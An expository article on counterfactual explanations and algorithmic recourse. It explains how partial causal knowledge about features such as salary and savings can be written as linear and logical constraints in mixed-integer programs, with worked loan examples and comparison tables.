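# Causal and Correlational Knowledge in Counterfactual Explanations: Partial Causal Models as Linear and Logical Constraints

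## Counterfactual search and why features cannot be changed one at a time

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision tells a person which changes to the facts on their record would have led to a different decision. Lenders, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and people who are refused usually want to know why and what they can do about it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea its standard form. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The bank does not have to describe how its model works, which may involve millions of variables and may be a trade secret.

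A model's features are the facts it takes as input, such as salary, savings, debt, age and length of employment, and they depend on one another. People with higher salaries tend to have more savings, and a person who moves to a new employer starts again from zero in length of employment. The simplest search methods ignore this and change each feature as if all the others would stay the same, so their advice can be impossible to follow, harder than necessary or ineffective. Researchers have therefore tried to build knowledge of these links into the search. This knowledge can be correlational, about which values tend to occur together in the data, or causal, about what else changes when a person changes one feature. Most people who build such a system have at best a partial causal model, which might include some of the causal links, their signs, their rough sizes or a few rules, but not all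 of the equations.

### The search as an optimisation problem

The search starts from the factual instance, the list of a person's actual feature values, for which the model gave the unwanted decision. It ends at a nearby list of values for which the model gives the wanted one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the problem in a form that covers most earlier work. Let x be the factual instance, h the model and δ the list of changes, one for each feature. The task is then to

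minimise cost(δ; x)

subject to h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), x + δ ∈ P and δ ∈ F.

The condition h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) requires the decision to flip. P is the set of plausible feature values, and plausibility constraints limit where the counterfactual may lie, for example to a region where real data occur. F is the set of changes this person can make, and actionability constraints limit how they can move from their present values. For example, age can only increase.

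A counterfactual can be plausible but not actionable, or actionable but not plausible. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctoral student from the Middle East who fails to get a US visa for a conference. Many successful applicants share the student's field, record and gender but were born elsewhere, so a counterfactual that changes only the place of birth is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a person may be able to carry out every step of a plan but end up with a combination of feature values rarely or never found in the data, where there is little reason to trust the model's output.

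*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) introduced the set F and made recourse a subject of study in machine learning. Recourse is a set of actions by which a person can obtain the decision they want. For linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the paper uses a standard optimisation program that returns either the easiest permitted action or a proof that none works. In a dataset of 30,000 credit-card holders, Ustun and colleagues found that some models left people with no way to obtain approval, and they traced this to a single feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A past default cannot be undone, but a lender could restore recourse by recording recent defaults instead.

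The choice of cost function can greatly change the result. Wachter and colleagues tested several on a model that predicts how well law students will do from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With an unweighted squared distance, the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race, which is coded only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's to −1.6. They then summed the absolute changes, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people's values usually are from the median. With this cost function, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed by credible amounts. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes also tends to alter few features, which makes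 the explanation shorter.

Ustun and colleagues use percentiles instead, so that raising income from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as harder than raising it from the 50th to the 55th. Both choices still treat effort as a distance between two profiles, which is not quite right, because distance is usually the same in both directions, while saving $500 is harder than spending it.

### A profile and a plan

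A counterfactual explanation describes a profile, but a person who wants the loan needs a plan for reaching it. The survey by Karimi and colleagues separates the two with a pair of questions from a loan applicant: "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" Anyone who can query the model can answer the first, because it concerns only the link between the model's inputs and output. The second also requires knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. Most of the methods in the survey answered only the first question, and several groups then read the difference δ as a list of things to do.

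This reading assumes that some features can change while all the others keep their values. The assumption is implicit in the expression x + δ, which adds the changes to the old values and leaves the rest unchanged. Wachter and colleagues include it in their definition, which compares the actual case with one in which some variables differ and "all other variables had remained constant". They call the assumption of independent variables naive but give reasons for accepting it.

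One reason for assuming that features change independently was that people can use a counterfactual explanation to check their record for mistakes. The assumption is right for this purpose, because if the bank has entered the wrong figure for an applicant's savings, correcting it changes no other entry. They also argued that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and hard to explain to a lay audience, and gave the example of a diabetes model whose inputs include number of pregnancies, age and body-mass index. They granted that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment to move a patient out of a risk group, might want counterfactuals from a causal model.

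Their case holds for explaining and contesting a decision. It is much weaker for their other purpose, helping people see what they could change to get a better result next time, because when an applicant actually changes one feature, other features in the record change too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that readers often turn a feature change into an action without noticing the step. Readers take an instruction to reduce the total number of credit lines to mean "cancel a card or repay a loan" only because they already have a rough causal model in mind.

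Treating features independently is still common. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) use this practice to distinguish counterfactual explanations from causal recourse methods, which they describe as tracing an action's effects on other features.

### Correlation, causation and causal graphs

A correlation between two values lets a person who knows one make a better guess at the other. If a bank learns that an applicant has a high salary, it can expect larger savings, and large savings also suggest a high salary. Causation, by contrast, has a direction. A raise may well lead a person to save more, but moving money into a savings account does not cause a raise.

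*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) explains why correlations alone cannot establish the direction of causation. If two features X and Y are correlated, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or an unmeasured third factor may cause both. For any pattern of data on X and Y, a model in which X causes Y and another in which Y causes X can both reproduce the pattern exactly, so a larger sample does not help. Determining the direction requires an experiment or an additional assumption.

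The direction of causation matters for advice. Li and colleagues give the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are linked in the data. Savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. If the applicant takes the action that requires the least effort under one hypothesis and the other is true, the mortgage is refused. An applicant who deals with both savings and debt gets the mortgage in either case, with slightly more effort.

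A causal graph is the usual way to write down such directions. It has a node for each feature and an arrow from each feature to those it directly affects. A feature's parents are the features with arrows into it, and its descendants are the features reachable from it by following the arrows. The graph has no loops, so no feature is its own descendant.

A structural causal model adds numbers to the graph. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, follow the standard definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the model consists of the observed features, a set of background variables that nobody observes, a function for each feature, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function gives a feature from its parents and its background variable, or noise term:

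feature := f(parents, noise).

The sign := assigns the value on its right to the feature on its left. Unlike an ordinary equation between salary and savings, the assignment cannot be rearranged to solve for salary. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the feature, such as a person's thrift or a gift from a relative.

An intervention sets a feature from outside by replacing its equation with a constant. This removes the arrows into the feature and leaves every other equation in force. Acting on a feature therefore differs from observing it. Observing large savings is a reason to revise one's guess about salary, but setting savings to a high value leaves salary unchanged. Setting salary to a high value does change savings, because salary still appears in the equation for savings.

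Interventions describe what happens to people in general, but a refused applicant needs to know what would happen to them in particular. Beretta shows the difference with a model of a drug. Nine patients in ten are well if they take the drug and ill if they don't, and for the tenth the reverse is true. Treating everybody leaves 90 per cent of patients well, against 10 per cent if nobody is treated, so treatment is the better policy. Yet a patient who took the drug and became ill must be one of the exceptions, and would have been well without it. The patient's outcome contains information about their noise term that the average leaves out.

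A structural counterfactual uses this information to give the values that a particular person would have after an intervention, with their noise terms kept fixed. Pearl named the three steps of the computation abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means working out the person's noise terms from their actual values. Action is the intervention, which replaces the equations of the features that the person changes. Prediction means recomputing all the features in the order of the arrows, using the old noise terms and the new equations. Karimi and colleagues note two conditions for a unique answer: no hidden factor may affect several features at once, and the equations must be invertible, so that the features determine the noise. Models that add the noise to a function of the parents satisfy the invertibility condition.

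A person's noise terms may not stay fixed. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, follows the advice to attend office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is much the same at the second attempt, but sleep and stress may be quite different, and all three are part of the noise. Similarly, a loan applicant's unmeasured circumstances may have changed by the time they reapply a year later. The structural counterfactual therefore describes a person whose unmeasured circumstances have not changed.

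### The loan example

Karimi and colleagues built a small example in which every quantity is known. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves a loan when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

The applicant's total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. A search that changes one feature at a time finds two ways to close the gap. Salary can rise by $25,000, to $100,000, or savings can rise by $5,000, to $30,000.

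In the world of the example, however, people put aside 30 per cent of what they earn:

savings := 0.3 × salary + noise.

Thirty per cent of the applicant's $75,000 salary is $22,500, and the applicant has $25,000 in savings, so the noise term is $2,500. If the applicant finds work that pays $85,000, the savings equation still holds and gives 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and the bank approves. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and $1.50 through savings, so a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000 is enough, whereas the independent search gave a raise of $25,000.

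| What the applicant does | What an independent search predicts | What happens when savings follow salary |
|---|---|---|
| Raises salary to $100,000 | Savings stay at $25,000; total 225,000; approval | Savings rise to $32,500; total 262,500; approval with 37,500 to spare |
| Raises savings to $30,000 | Salary stays at $75,000; total 225,000; approval | The same |
| Raises salary to $85,000 | Savings stay at $25,000; total 210,000; refusal | Savings rise to $28,000; total 225,000; approval |

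The example also shows that distance and effort can differ. The applicant who earns $85,000 ends up with both features changed, and so is further from the starting point than the applicant who only adds $5,000 to savings. But $3,000 of the change in savings required no deliberate act. When Karimi and colleagues counted only the deliberate changes, each as a fraction of its feature's range, the raise was about half as large as the extra savings. Their method of minimal interventions starts from this result and searches for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest profile.

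A correlation between salary and savings would have been useful for predicting the direction in which savings change after the raise. It would have misled an applicant who chose to save more, because saving more does not increase salary, even though the two rise together in the data.

### When a counterfactual can serve as an action

The independent search is exactly right only in the row of the table where the applicant changes savings, because savings have no descendants among the features and so nothing else changes. Proposition 3.1 of Karimi and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose a person acts directly on the features whose values in the nearest counterfactual x + δ differ from their present values. In general, the person then reaches x + δ, and so is guaranteed the wanted decision, if and only if those features have no descendants.

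The proof follows the three steps. A feature the person sets takes the value they chose. A feature they leave alone changes only if one of its parents has changed, which can happen only if it is a descendant of something they set. If the features they set have no descendants, every other feature keeps its old value and the outcome is x + δ. If there is a descendant whose equation responds to the change, the outcome is a different point, and the search gives no guarantee about it.

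In the proposition, "descendants" means only those features that the person does not also set. The guarantee therefore still holds for an applicant who sets both salary and savings, even though savings descend from salary. The words "in general" allow for exceptions that Karimi and colleagues set aside as rare, such as an equation that changes in steps, where a small change in the parent leaves the descendant unchanged. An applicant without the guarantee may still get the loan. The applicant who raises salary to $100,000 ends up with $7,500 more in savings than predicted and gets the loan, but has raised salary by $15,000 more than necessary.

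The applicant could stay within the proposition in two obvious ways, but both have drawbacks. They could act only on features without descendants, which would rule out a better job as a route to the loan. Or they could deliberately hold the descendants fixed. To earn $100,000 and keep savings at exactly $25,000, they would have to get rid of the extra $7,500 they would otherwise have saved. The cost function adds no cost for this because savings do not change, and in other settings holding a feature fixed may be difficult or impossible.

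If no feature affects any other, the guarantee always holds. Researchers call this condition the assumption of independently manipulable features, and Plečko and colleagues draw it as a causal graph in which the only arrows run from each feature to the decision. As this graph shows, a method without a causal model still relies on causal claims, because it sets every effect of one feature on another to zero. For salary and savings, that is a stronger and less likely claim than a rough guess at the size of the effect.

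### Advice that asks too much and advice that fails

In the loan example, the downstream change helps the applicant, so the independent search recommends a larger change than necessary. If the downstream change works against the applicant, the recommended change is too small and the advice fails. Plečko and colleagues show this with a cash loan that depends on income and total expenditure, both in standardised units. The lender approves if income minus expenditure is at least 1. A person with income 1 and expenditure 0.5 has a gap of only 0.5, so the lender refuses. If the person can change only income, the independent search recommends raising it by 0.5, to 1.5.

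People who earn more also spend more, though:

expenditure := α × income + noise,

where α is the share of each extra unit of income that goes on extra spending. Let income rise by δ. The person's noise term stays the same, so expenditure rises by αδ, and the gap becomes

(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ.

The lender requires this to be at least 1, which gives

δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − α)), for α below 1.

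Plečko and colleagues print the inequality with the sign of αδ reversed, but their solution is correct. If α is 0, the required rise is 0.5, and the independent search recommends the right amount. A person who spends half of any extra income needs a rise of 1, twice the recommended amount. The required rise is 2.5 at α = 0.8 and 5 at α = 0.9, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. If α is 1 or more, no rise is enough, because expenditure increases at least as fast as income. The recommended rise of 0.5 is too small for every positive α, and the person finds this out only after earning the extra money and applying again.

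If α were negative, so that people spent less as they earned more, the same formula would give a required rise below 0.5, and the independent search would recommend a larger rise than necessary. The direction of the error depends on the sign of the downstream effect and on how the model weights the affected feature. An analyst who knows only that α is positive can conclude that a rise of 0.5 is too small, and a reliable upper limit on α below 1 would be enough to compute a sufficient rise.

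The problem also arises outside lending. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that wants a better rice harvest and whose main choice is where to put the paddy. A counterfactual search might recommend higher ground. But temperature falls by about one degree Celsius for every 100 metres of elevation, and the colder air may cancel the benefit, so moving the paddy may not improve the predicted yield.

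Two features can change together without one causing the other. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. One applicant follows the advice to earn more by moving to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, so they may still fall short. Another stays put and waits for a raise. Both features go up, so a smaller raise than the one the lender named is enough. In the first case, the change of job altered both features, and the higher income did not itself shorten the applicant's employment. A causal graph that contains only the model's features has no node for the change of job, so an analyst who wants to predict the result has to add one or treat the move as a joint intervention on both features.

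Ustun and colleagues similarly warn that when a list names only the features to change, a person may make every listed change and still be refused because they also changed an unlisted feature without knowing it mattered. The researchers suggest also listing the features that must not change, or recommending a somewhat larger change as a buffer. If following the advice itself changes the unlisted feature, neither remedy helps unless someone has worked out by how much.

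Features can also be linked through time. In another case from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant can qualify either with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the same job. If the raise would take six months of especially hard work, pursuing it is pointless, since the applicant will qualify by then anyway. An applicant who needs the loan at once and has an offer of a better-paid job would do better to focus on income.

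## Writing partial knowledge as linear and logical constraints

An analyst may know that people save part of any raise without knowing the full equation for savings. A counterfactual search can use this knowledge by requiring every answer to satisfy an inequality, such as savings rising by at least 30 per cent of the rise in salary. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, propose including knowledge of correlations, or even a partial causal model, through "additional linear and logical constraints". Such constraints suit mixed-integer programming, which Ustun and colleagues used for linear models.

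### Mixed-integer programming

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. In the loan example, let s be the rise in salary and v the rise in savings, in dollars. The applicant is 25,000 short and each dollar of savings counts five times, so the bank approves if s + 5v ≥ 25,000. If each change costs its share of the applicant's present value, the program is

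minimise s / 75,000 + v / 25,000

subject to s + 5v ≥ 25,000, s ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0.

Each inequality confines the answer to one side of a straight line, and together they define a region with corners. Because the cost is also linear, one of the corners has the lowest cost in the region. The two corners are a $25,000 raise with no extra savings, which has a cost of 0.33, and $5,000 in extra savings with no raise, which has a cost of 0.20. The solution is therefore to save an extra $5,000.

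A feature may also decrease, and the absolute value of a change is not a linear function. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, handles this in the standard way, using two non-negative variables, one for the increase and one for the decrease, and minimises their weighted sum.

Many features take only whole numbers, such as the number of credit cards, or only the values 0 and 1, such as whether a person has a savings account. A linear program might return 2.5 cards, and rounding this to 2 or 3 could lose the approval or raise the cost more than necessary. A mixed-integer linear program requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Solvers usually start by dropping that requirement. The cost of the resulting answer is a lower limit on the cost of any whole-number answer, because removing a requirement can never raise the minimum cost. If the answer contains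 2.5 cards, the solver splits the problem into one with at most 2 cards and one with at least 3, and repeats the procedure on each. It discards any branch whose lower limit exceeds the cost of the best whole-number answer found so far. It ends with either a lowest-cost answer and a proof that no other answer costs less, or a proof that no answer exists.

### The integer program for linear models

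In Ustun and colleagues' program, the user lists the changes a person may make to each feature. In their data on credit-card holders, education has levels from 0 to 3 and can only rise, and the number of low-spending months in the last six is a whole number from 0 to 6. The most recent payment has 1,418 permitted values between $0 and $7,081, about $5 apart.

Let x̂ⱼ be the present value of feature j, wⱼ its weight in the model and aⱼₖ the kth permitted change. The program has an indicator variable zⱼₖ for each permitted change, which is 1 if the person makes that change and 0 otherwise. Another indicator, uⱼ, is 1 if the feature stays as it is. Two equations connect these to δⱼ, the change in the feature:

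uⱼ + Σₖ zⱼₖ = 1

δⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ zⱼₖ

The first makes the program choose exactly one option for each feature, and the second converts that choice into an amount. The model approves if its score, Σⱼ wⱼ(x̂ⱼ + δⱼ) plus a constant, is at least 0. Since the present values x̂ⱼ are fixed, the weighted changes wⱼδⱼ must add up to at least the shortfall. In the loan example this is again s + 5v ≥ 25,000.

The cost is Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ zⱼₖ, where the user computes each cⱼₖ in advance. The solver uses only these numbers, so the cost of a change can follow any curve. The program can therefore use percentiles, which do not rise linearly with income.

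The grid can change the answer. Suppose the loan applicant's salary can rise only in steps of $5,000 and savings only in steps of $2,000. The lowest-cost option is then a $5,000 raise with $4,000 of extra savings, which has a cost of 0.227 instead of 0.20 and changes two features instead of one. Ustun and colleagues show that the excess cost shrinks as the grid becomes finer, when cost is proportional to the length of the vector of changes. They also prove that a grid containing the largest and smallest change to each feature never causes a false report that recourse is impossible. Their alternative program has no grid for continuous features, but it accepts only linear costs.

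Users can add their own logical constraints. Since 1 − uⱼ equals 1 when feature j changes, the inequality Σ(1 − uⱼ) ≤ 1, summed over a group of features, allows at most one of them to change. Ustun and colleagues use a similar inequality to offer the applicant several options. After each solution, they forbid the exact combination of features it changed and solve again, until they have enough options or none remain.

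### Domain knowledge as inequalities

Parmentier and Vidal work with tree ensembles, models in which many decision trees vote, so their program needs extra variables to trace a person's path through each tree. They list several kinds of domain knowledge that an analyst can add to the program, writing x̂ᵢ for the current value of feature i and xᵢ for its new value.

For a fixed feature, such as place of birth, the constraint is xᵢ = x̂ᵢ. For a monotonic feature that can only increase, it is xᵢ ≥ x̂ᵢ. If the feature is 1 for people with a doctorate and 0 for everyone else, this inequality rules out counterfactuals in which someone loses a doctorate.

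Parmentier and Vidal represent a categorical feature by one indicator per category, νᵢʲ, which is 1 if feature i is in category j. Exactly one of a feature's indicators must be 1. Their monotonic constraint for these features, νᵢ ≥ ν̂ᵢ, keeps the indicator of the present category at 1 and therefore every other indicator at 0, so the feature cannot change. An analyst who wants to let education rise therefore has to treat its levels as ordered numbers.

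For linear relations between features, the list gives A(x − x̂) ≤ b, where x and x̂ now hold all the features and each row of the coefficient table A produces one inequality. To require that savings rise by at least 30 per cent of any raise, the analyst rewrites v ≥ 0.3s as 0.3s − v ≤ 0. The row of A then has 0.3 under salary and −1 under savings, and the entry of b is 0. Adding a second row with both signs reversed forces v = 0.3s. If the analyst knows only that people save between 20 and 40 per cent of a raise, the two rows are 0.2s − v ≤ 0 and v − 0.4s ≤ 0.

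For two yes-or-no features coded as 0 or 1, the implication "if x₁ is true then x₂ is true" becomes the constraint x₂ ≥ x₁. This excludes only x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, the combination that breaks the implication. If x₁ records a doctorate and x₂ a bachelor's degree, the program cannot recommend a doctorate without a bachelor's degree.

The version for categories works the same way. Suppose that feature 1 can be in category 1 or 2 only if feature 2 is in category 3 or 4. The constraint is

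ν₂³ + ν₂⁴ ≥ ν₁¹ + ν₁².

Exactly one indicator of each feature is 1, so each side equals 1 if its feature is in one of the named categories and 0 if not. The line is therefore the yes-or-no inequality applied to two groups of categories.

For limited resources, such as time, Parmentier and Vidal write g(x) ≤ b, where g computes the amount used. Suppose an applicant has 12 months, can save $500 a month and could take a nine-month course. If they have to do one after the other, the constraint is v/500 + 9c ≤ 12, where v is the amount saved and c is 1 if they take the course. If they can do both at once, the analyst needs two limits, v/500 ≤ 12 and 9c ≤ 12. In the loan example, saving $5,000 takes ten months, so the applicant has time for the course only if they can do both at once.

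Parmentier and Vidal used little of this list in their experiments. Where the data included age and sex, they required that age not fall and that sex stay the same. They set no relations between features, so their results don't show how such relations would affect the advice.

### Rules on states and rules on changes

Some of these constraints apply only to the new values, while others compare the new values with the old. The rule that a person with a doctorate must have a bachelor's degree is a constraint on states, a kind of plausibility constraint, because it applies whatever the old values were. The rule that age cannot decrease is a constraint on changes, a kind of actionability constraint, because it excludes a new age only by comparison with the old one.

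Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, show why rules on states are not enough. Their example is advice to get a master's degree with no change in age. Many people of the same age may hold a master's degree, so a check of the new profile against the data would accept it, even though the change itself is impossible. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how often a search recommends infeasible changes when it varies each feature independently. Of the counterfactuals that changed education, over a third were infeasible, mostly because they recommended a higher degree at the same age. Among highly educated people, up to half of all counterfactuals recommended a lower degree. They removed these cases after the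 search, but noted that building the rules into the search would be more efficient. Filtering can also leave a person with no advice if the search never produced the feasible change that exists.

To write "if education rises a level, age rises by at least two years" as a constraint, let δₑ be the change in education level and δₐ the change in age. If every level takes two years, the rule is

δₐ ≥ 2δₑ.

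If the analyst knows only that any rise in education takes at least two years in total, the rule needs an indicator r, which can be 0 or 1:

δₑ ≤ 3r

δₐ ≥ 2r

Education has levels 0 to 3, so it can rise by at most 3. If it rises at all, the upper line forces r to be 1, and the lower line then requires age to rise by at least two years. If education stays the same, r can be 0 and age can rise by any amount or not at all. The 3 is a big-M constant, a number large enough that its inequality has no effect when the indicator is 1.

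The education rule applies in only one direction. Mahajan and colleagues explain that a higher degree means a higher age because education takes time, but a higher age does not require a higher degree, because nobody has listed all the reasons why age might increase. The rule also works only if age is allowed to change. Age is immutable in the credit data of Ustun and colleagues, so adding the rule there would make any increase in education impossible. Age instead belongs with the features that Karimi and colleagues call mutable but not actionable, which a person cannot set directly but which change as a result of something else. A credit score is another example.

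*GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule with different numbers as an example, requiring age to rise by more than four years if education changes to a higher level. The rule is written in a small language of IF–THEN statements that can refer to both the old and the new value of every feature. Another command groups features such as education and income, so that the search considers only combinations of values that occur in the data. The grouping is purely correlational and restricts which values can appear together, while the education rule is causal and restricts how values can change.

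*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) requires only that age rise by some amount if education rises, and that it not fall if education stays the same. Neither condition covers a fall in education, so on their own they would allow a counterfactual with a lower age and a lower degree. An analyst can rule this out by adding the constraint that age never falls.

Confusing a rule about changes with a rule about states can block valid changes and allow impossible ones. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no feature for "married" and another for "single", and both are 0 for everyone else. A limit of one change within the pair would stop a married person from becoming single, because that changes both features. It would also let a married person become single while remaining married, because that changes only one. The correct rule requires the two new values to add up to at most 1. Russell handles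 a harder case in credit data, where "months since most recent delinquency" holds either a number of months or a code such as −7 or −8 for special situations. He gives each code its own indicator, adds one for the ordinary case, and requires the indicators to add up to 1. The number of months can differ from a default value only if the indicator for the ordinary case is 1.

For a linear relation, working with changes also means that the analyst does not need to know the noise term. In the loan example, subtracting the old savings equation from the new one cancels that term and leaves v = 0.3s. The same relation written as a rule on states, new savings = 0.3 × new salary, would contradict even the applicant's present record, because it leaves out their noise term of $2,500.

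### If-then rules and linkages

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed cross-feature rules of these methods. Its purpose is to identify people who cannot reverse a refusal through any permitted action. This requires every rule to be exact, because a missing rule makes recourse look possible when it is not.

One example in their paper links employment to weekly working hours, which must be 0 for a person without a job. The paper gives the inequality employed ≤ 168 × hours, where 168 is the number of hours in a week. This appears to be the wrong way round, because it requires employed people to work some hours but lets unemployed people work any number of hours. The rule they describe in words is hours ≤ 168 × employed.

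They also give a general recipe for rules of the form "if feature 1 changes by at least c, feature 2 changes by d". With an indicator r, a large constant M and a tiny number ε, it is

M × r ≥ δ₁ − c + ε

M × (1 − r) ≥ c − δ₁

δ₂ = d × r

If δ₁ reaches c, the right side of the top line is positive, so r must be 1 and feature 2 changes by d. If δ₁ is below c, the right side of the middle line is positive, so r must be 0 and feature 2 does not change. These constraints are therefore stronger than an if-then rule, because they also prevent feature 2 from changing for any other reason. Applied to education and age, they would not let anyone grow older without also gaining education. Replacing the last line with δ₂ ≥ d × r restores the if-then rule.

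The constant M must also be at least as large as the largest gap between δ₁ and c, in either direction. Kothari and colleagues set it to the largest possible value of δ₁, minus c. For a yes-or-no feature that can change from 0 to 1, with c = 1, this gives M = 0, and the top two lines then contradict each other.

For features that are hard to describe with a simple formula, the analyst can list every valid combination of values and make a table showing which combinations a person can reach from which others. The table can allow a move from a bachelor's to a master's degree but not the reverse.

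Kothari and colleagues' experiments also used "directional linkages," in which an action on one feature changes another by a set amount. In a German credit dataset, each extra year at the same address adds a year to age, and so does reaching one year of employment. Writing both as one sum would add two years to the age of an applicant who did both in the same year. Separate inequalities, each making age rise by at least as much as one of these features, correctly require only one year.

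Another linkage, in FICO's home-equity credit data, ties having at least two revolving accounts with a balance to having at least two revolving accounts. Read literally, it would make an applicant who pays off a balance lose an account as well. A rule on states would avoid this by requiring that anyone with at least two revolving accounts carrying a balance has at least two revolving accounts.

### What a constraint leaves out of the loan example

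An inequality divides combinations of values into permitted and forbidden ones. A causal arrow also distinguishes acting on the cause from acting on the effect. The table shows what happens when an analyst adds different rules about salary and savings to the linear program for the loan applicant. The last rule constrains states, and the others constrain changes.

| Rule added | Cheapest answer | Cost | Can the applicant just save more? |
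|---|---|---|---|
| None | Savings +$5,000 | 0.200 | Yes |
| v ≥ 0.3s | Savings +$5,000 | 0.200 | Yes |
| v = 0.3s | Salary +$10,000, savings +$3,000 | 0.253 | No |
| 0.2s ≤ v ≤ 0.4s | Salary +$8,333, savings +$3,333 | 0.244 | No |
| New savings = 0.3 × new salary | Salary +$15,000, savings +$2,000 | 0.280 | No |

The inequality v ≥ 0.3s does not change the answer. The program's solution already has no raise, so it requires only that savings not fall. The applicant still does not find out that a $10,000 raise would be enough.

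The equation v = 0.3s leads to this raise, but the program adds 0.12 to the cost for the $3,000 of savings that follow from it. The raise itself costs only 0.133, less than the 0.20 for saving $5,000. Removing savings from the cost function does not solve the problem, because without the equation the program could then recommend any amount of extra savings without increasing the cost.

The equation also rules out saving more without a raise, a sensible choice that works in the example. An applicant who saves an extra $5,000 this way has v = 5,000 and s = 0, which violates v = 0.3s. Those savings would satisfy the equation only with a raise of $16,667.

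Both problems arise because the constraint has no causal direction. The inequality v ≥ 0.3s is the same as s ≤ v/0.3, so an analyst who thinks raises lead to savings would write the same constraint as one who thinks savings let people train for better-paid jobs. A yes-or-no implication has the same limitation. Kothari and colleagues mention that retirement affects working days but not the reverse. The inequality days ≤ 7 × (1 − retired) excludes a retired person with working days, but it does not specify which feature changes in response to the other.

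If an effect is known only as a range, the program can choose whichever value in the range suits it best. For example, if the analyst knows only that people save between 20 and 40 per cent of a raise, the program assumes 40 per cent, because that allows the smallest raise, and recommends $8,333. The applicant actually saves 30 per cent, so the total rises by 2.5 × 8,333 = 20,833, and the bank refuses again. The applicant needs a raise that works for every share in the range, such as $12,500, which is enough even if the applicant saves only 20 per cent.

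An inequality is more useful when the downstream effect works against the applicant. In the cash loan described by Plečko and colleagues, the lender looks at income minus expenditure, and expenditure rises with income. If the analyst requires expenditure to rise by at least half of any extra income, the program keeps that rise as small as possible, at exactly half, and recommends the correct income rise of 1. But this constraint too forbids a sensible action, which is cutting spending without earning more.

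Equations between features also undermine the guarantee that Ustun and colleagues proved for their grid. Their proof chooses the best extreme value of each feature separately, which is impossible when an equation links two features. With salary steps of $5,000 and savings steps of $2,000, the smallest changes that satisfy v = 0.3s are a $20,000 raise and a $6,000 increase in savings. Their cost is 0.507, twice what is necessary. If the analyst also capped the raise at $15,000, the program would find no recourse for the applicant, although a $10,000 raise is enough. Users who add such an equation should choose grids that fit it or keep the linked features continuous.

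Nor does an inequality determine the order of events. Karimi and colleagues write the condition that a patient may have heart surgery only after treatment has brought their blood pressure under control as

[blood pressure = normal] ≥ [heart = surgery],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The inequality requires both to hold at the end, but a plan with the operation first would satisfy it equally well.

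### How causal the 2019 program was

Parmentier and Vidal describe the extra constraints of Ustun and colleagues as "representing a partial causal model". The integer program can encode such a model, since users can add any linear relation between the indicators or the changes, but the 2019 paper contains very little of this. The constraints in its credit-card experiment each apply to a single feature. They keep whole-number features whole, prevent education from falling and hold the immutable features fixed. Karimi and colleagues likewise note that the conditions on a feature in the 2019 program depend only on that feature's present value.

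Whether this counts as a partial causal model depends on how broadly the term is used. Mahajan and colleagues count even the rule that age cannot decrease as part of a causal model, and by that definition the 2019 program has one. But the program has no arrows between features, so when the applicant changes one feature, the others are unaffected.

The paper's recommendations show what can go wrong when constraints are missing. One refused applicant in the credit-card data could obtain approval by raising their most recent payment from $0 to $790. The model also uses the largest payment of the last six months, which cannot be smaller than the most recent one. The constraints do not connect the two, so the program never checks whether the largest payment would have to rise too. For a 28-year-old in another dataset, the recommended changes included raising the number of payments that were 60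 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model gave this feature a positive weight, and the analyst had set no rule against increasing it.

Kothari and colleagues, including Ustun, measured the effect of leaving out cross-feature rules. They ran the 2019 program on a linear model and the FICO data with limits on single features only, then compared its advice with a complete list of the profiles each person could reach. The program recommended an action to 85.9 per cent of the people the model refused, although only 77.8 per cent could obtain approval. For 41.1 per cent of those refused, the recommended action broke at least one rule. When the researchers also let features change in prohibited directions, 99.9 per cent received an action and 95.5 per cent received one that broke a rule.

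| Dataset | People | Refused applicants whose advice broke a rule, 2019 program | Same, method of Mothilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 5,842 | 41.1% | 34.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 40.7% | 34.6% |

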